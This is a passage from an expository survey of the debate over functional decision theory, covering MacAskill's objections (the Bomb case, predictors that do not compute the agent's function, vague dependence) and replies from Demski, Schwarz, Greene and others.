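MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the agent's earlier beliefs. Suppose he used to think that he preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, though he should obviously have hummus. Demski answers that even by those earlier beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich MacAskill turns out to prefer, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too. Its choice can differ from an updating agent's when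 its response to what it sees affects either its chance of seeing it, as in the Bomb case, or what it would have received had it seen something else, as in Demski's weekly coin bet.

Other replies point out that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left, so a real agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake. The real agent's response to the bomb didn't affect the prediction, so FDT and its rivals all recommend Right. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. One commenter thinks the objection works in this version against people who care only about themselves, because updateless decision theory can't represent such a preference.

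*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity. In its version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, which she can do without simulating anyone. FDT still recommends Left, so the objection does not depend on a badly specified simulation.

Another commenter thinks that the enormous odds and the horrible death distort people's judgement, since most people would not press a button that paid $100 but had the same tiny chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left now seems more reasonable, although an agent that sees the fine still pays $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right.

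A real agent would also have reason to doubt the predictor's record. Suppose that before seeing the boxes, the agent thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor plants a bomb whatever she predicts. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the policy of taking Left would cost about $1,000 on average, so an FDT agent would take Right. Such doubts limit how often an FDT agent would choose to burn, but they don't apply to MacAskill's case, where the agent is certain that the predictor is reliable.

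### Which agents should one compare?

Schwarz points out that which agents do better depends on the comparison. CDT agents do better among agents that have already received a blackmail letter, while FDT agents often do better among all the agents a blackmailer might approach. He accepts both comparisons but prefers to compare how agents do across many decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test, but admits that he can't prove the test is the right one.

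He also argues that FDT can make an agent worse off even when nobody reads it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position takes his existence as given, has no children and lives more happily.

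A commenter replies that if FDT recommended childlessness, fewer FDT agents would exist to face the choice, so FDT still does better overall. This answer counts never being born as a loss. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better, since they have worse lives among people who exist and face this choice.

### When does a predictor compute the agent's function?

An FDT agent needs to know whether the prediction depends on its decision function. MacAskill argues that in most Newcomb problems it does not. For example, the predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. She isn't running anything like the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her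 forecasts.

Several defenders accept the result and deny that it is a problem. A Scot who takes both boxes is still a Scot, so the predictor still expects her to one-box. Demski thinks there may be partial dependence. Suppose one Scot in ten read a certain fairy tale as a child, and it affects how they reason about the boxes. If a Scot from this group imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the rest of the group doing so too. That might or might not be enough to change the prediction.

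A deeper difficulty is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different functions. But if the foreign makers use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in different notation. Their physical workings don't settle which description is right.

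One commenter replies that the difference in notation doesn't matter. If a French simulation returns "deux boîtes" whenever the agent returns "two boxes", the agent can translate between the two answers, and that is all it needs. MacAskill also worries that too many translations are possible. Under a strange enough translation, part of the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must rule this out, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

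MacAskill also objects that FDT makes large differences in advice depend on tiny physical ones. In a series of cases that runs from a lesion to a full predictor, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, FDT's advice must switch at some point from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders answer that all decision theories have such switches. For example, if one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, a traveller will eventually switch to another. But each penny changes the value of staying at the hotel only slightly. For FDT to use this defence, dependence would have to come in degrees, and nobody has yet provided a general way to measure it.

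Schwarz raises a logical problem with imagining that a function returns something it does not. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, the supposition that it recommends two-boxing implies both that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent that hasn't finished deciding is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet know what its function returns. But this comparison doesn't specify what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines each answer.

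Demski says that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He once argued that causal theorists must face the same problem because physics is mathematics, but he has since withdrawn it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that if the predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be correct. MacAskill challenges that assumption by asking when such dependence exists and what determines whether it does.

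### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene thinks both sides can treat decision theory as an experimental science. In a drug trial, researchers change the treatment, hold everything else constant and see how patients do. In decision theory, one can test either acts or whole theories. If one changes the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If one changes the agent's theory before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. The results are the same whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

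This test does not favour acting on every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the agent's act nor its theory affects whether it has the lesion, so theories that recommend smoking do better. Theories that recommend buying the random coin to escape Death also do better, because half the buyers survive.

Greene prefers to test theories by how well the agents who follow them do. A person may fail to meet her goals because of limited abilities, false beliefs or bad luck, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should be those who tend to do best. A causal theorist can reply that agents in Newcomb's problem do not have equal luck, since only some of them find a full box.

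Greene's test also gives FDT less support than its defenders might want. The test starts when an agent can first adopt a theory, so it excludes predictions made before the agent was born. In the Bomb case, it favours taking Left only if the predictor examined the agent after that starting point. Greene also doubts that any single theory does best in every suitable test.

MacAskill objects that the best theory to follow in practice would not resemble any of the three. People can't carry out these calculations at every moment, so they do better with rough rules. Greene sets this objection aside in his main test by assuming that agents can think without limit, but he accepts a separate test for agents with limited time and ability. FDT could do best on the idealised test and still be a poor procedure for a real person to follow.

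*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. It proposes that a person should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. She would then pay the driver, refuse blackmail and take Left in the Bomb case, but she could still call these acts irrational, as Parfit would. She would do them out of loyalty to her earlier self.

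This gives people almost the same advice as FDT, because hardly anyone is read closely enough before committing for the difference to matter. It may give a program different advice. If a driver has already copied a CDT program's code, the program has no causal reason to commit to paying her, whereas a program that already followed FDT would pay.
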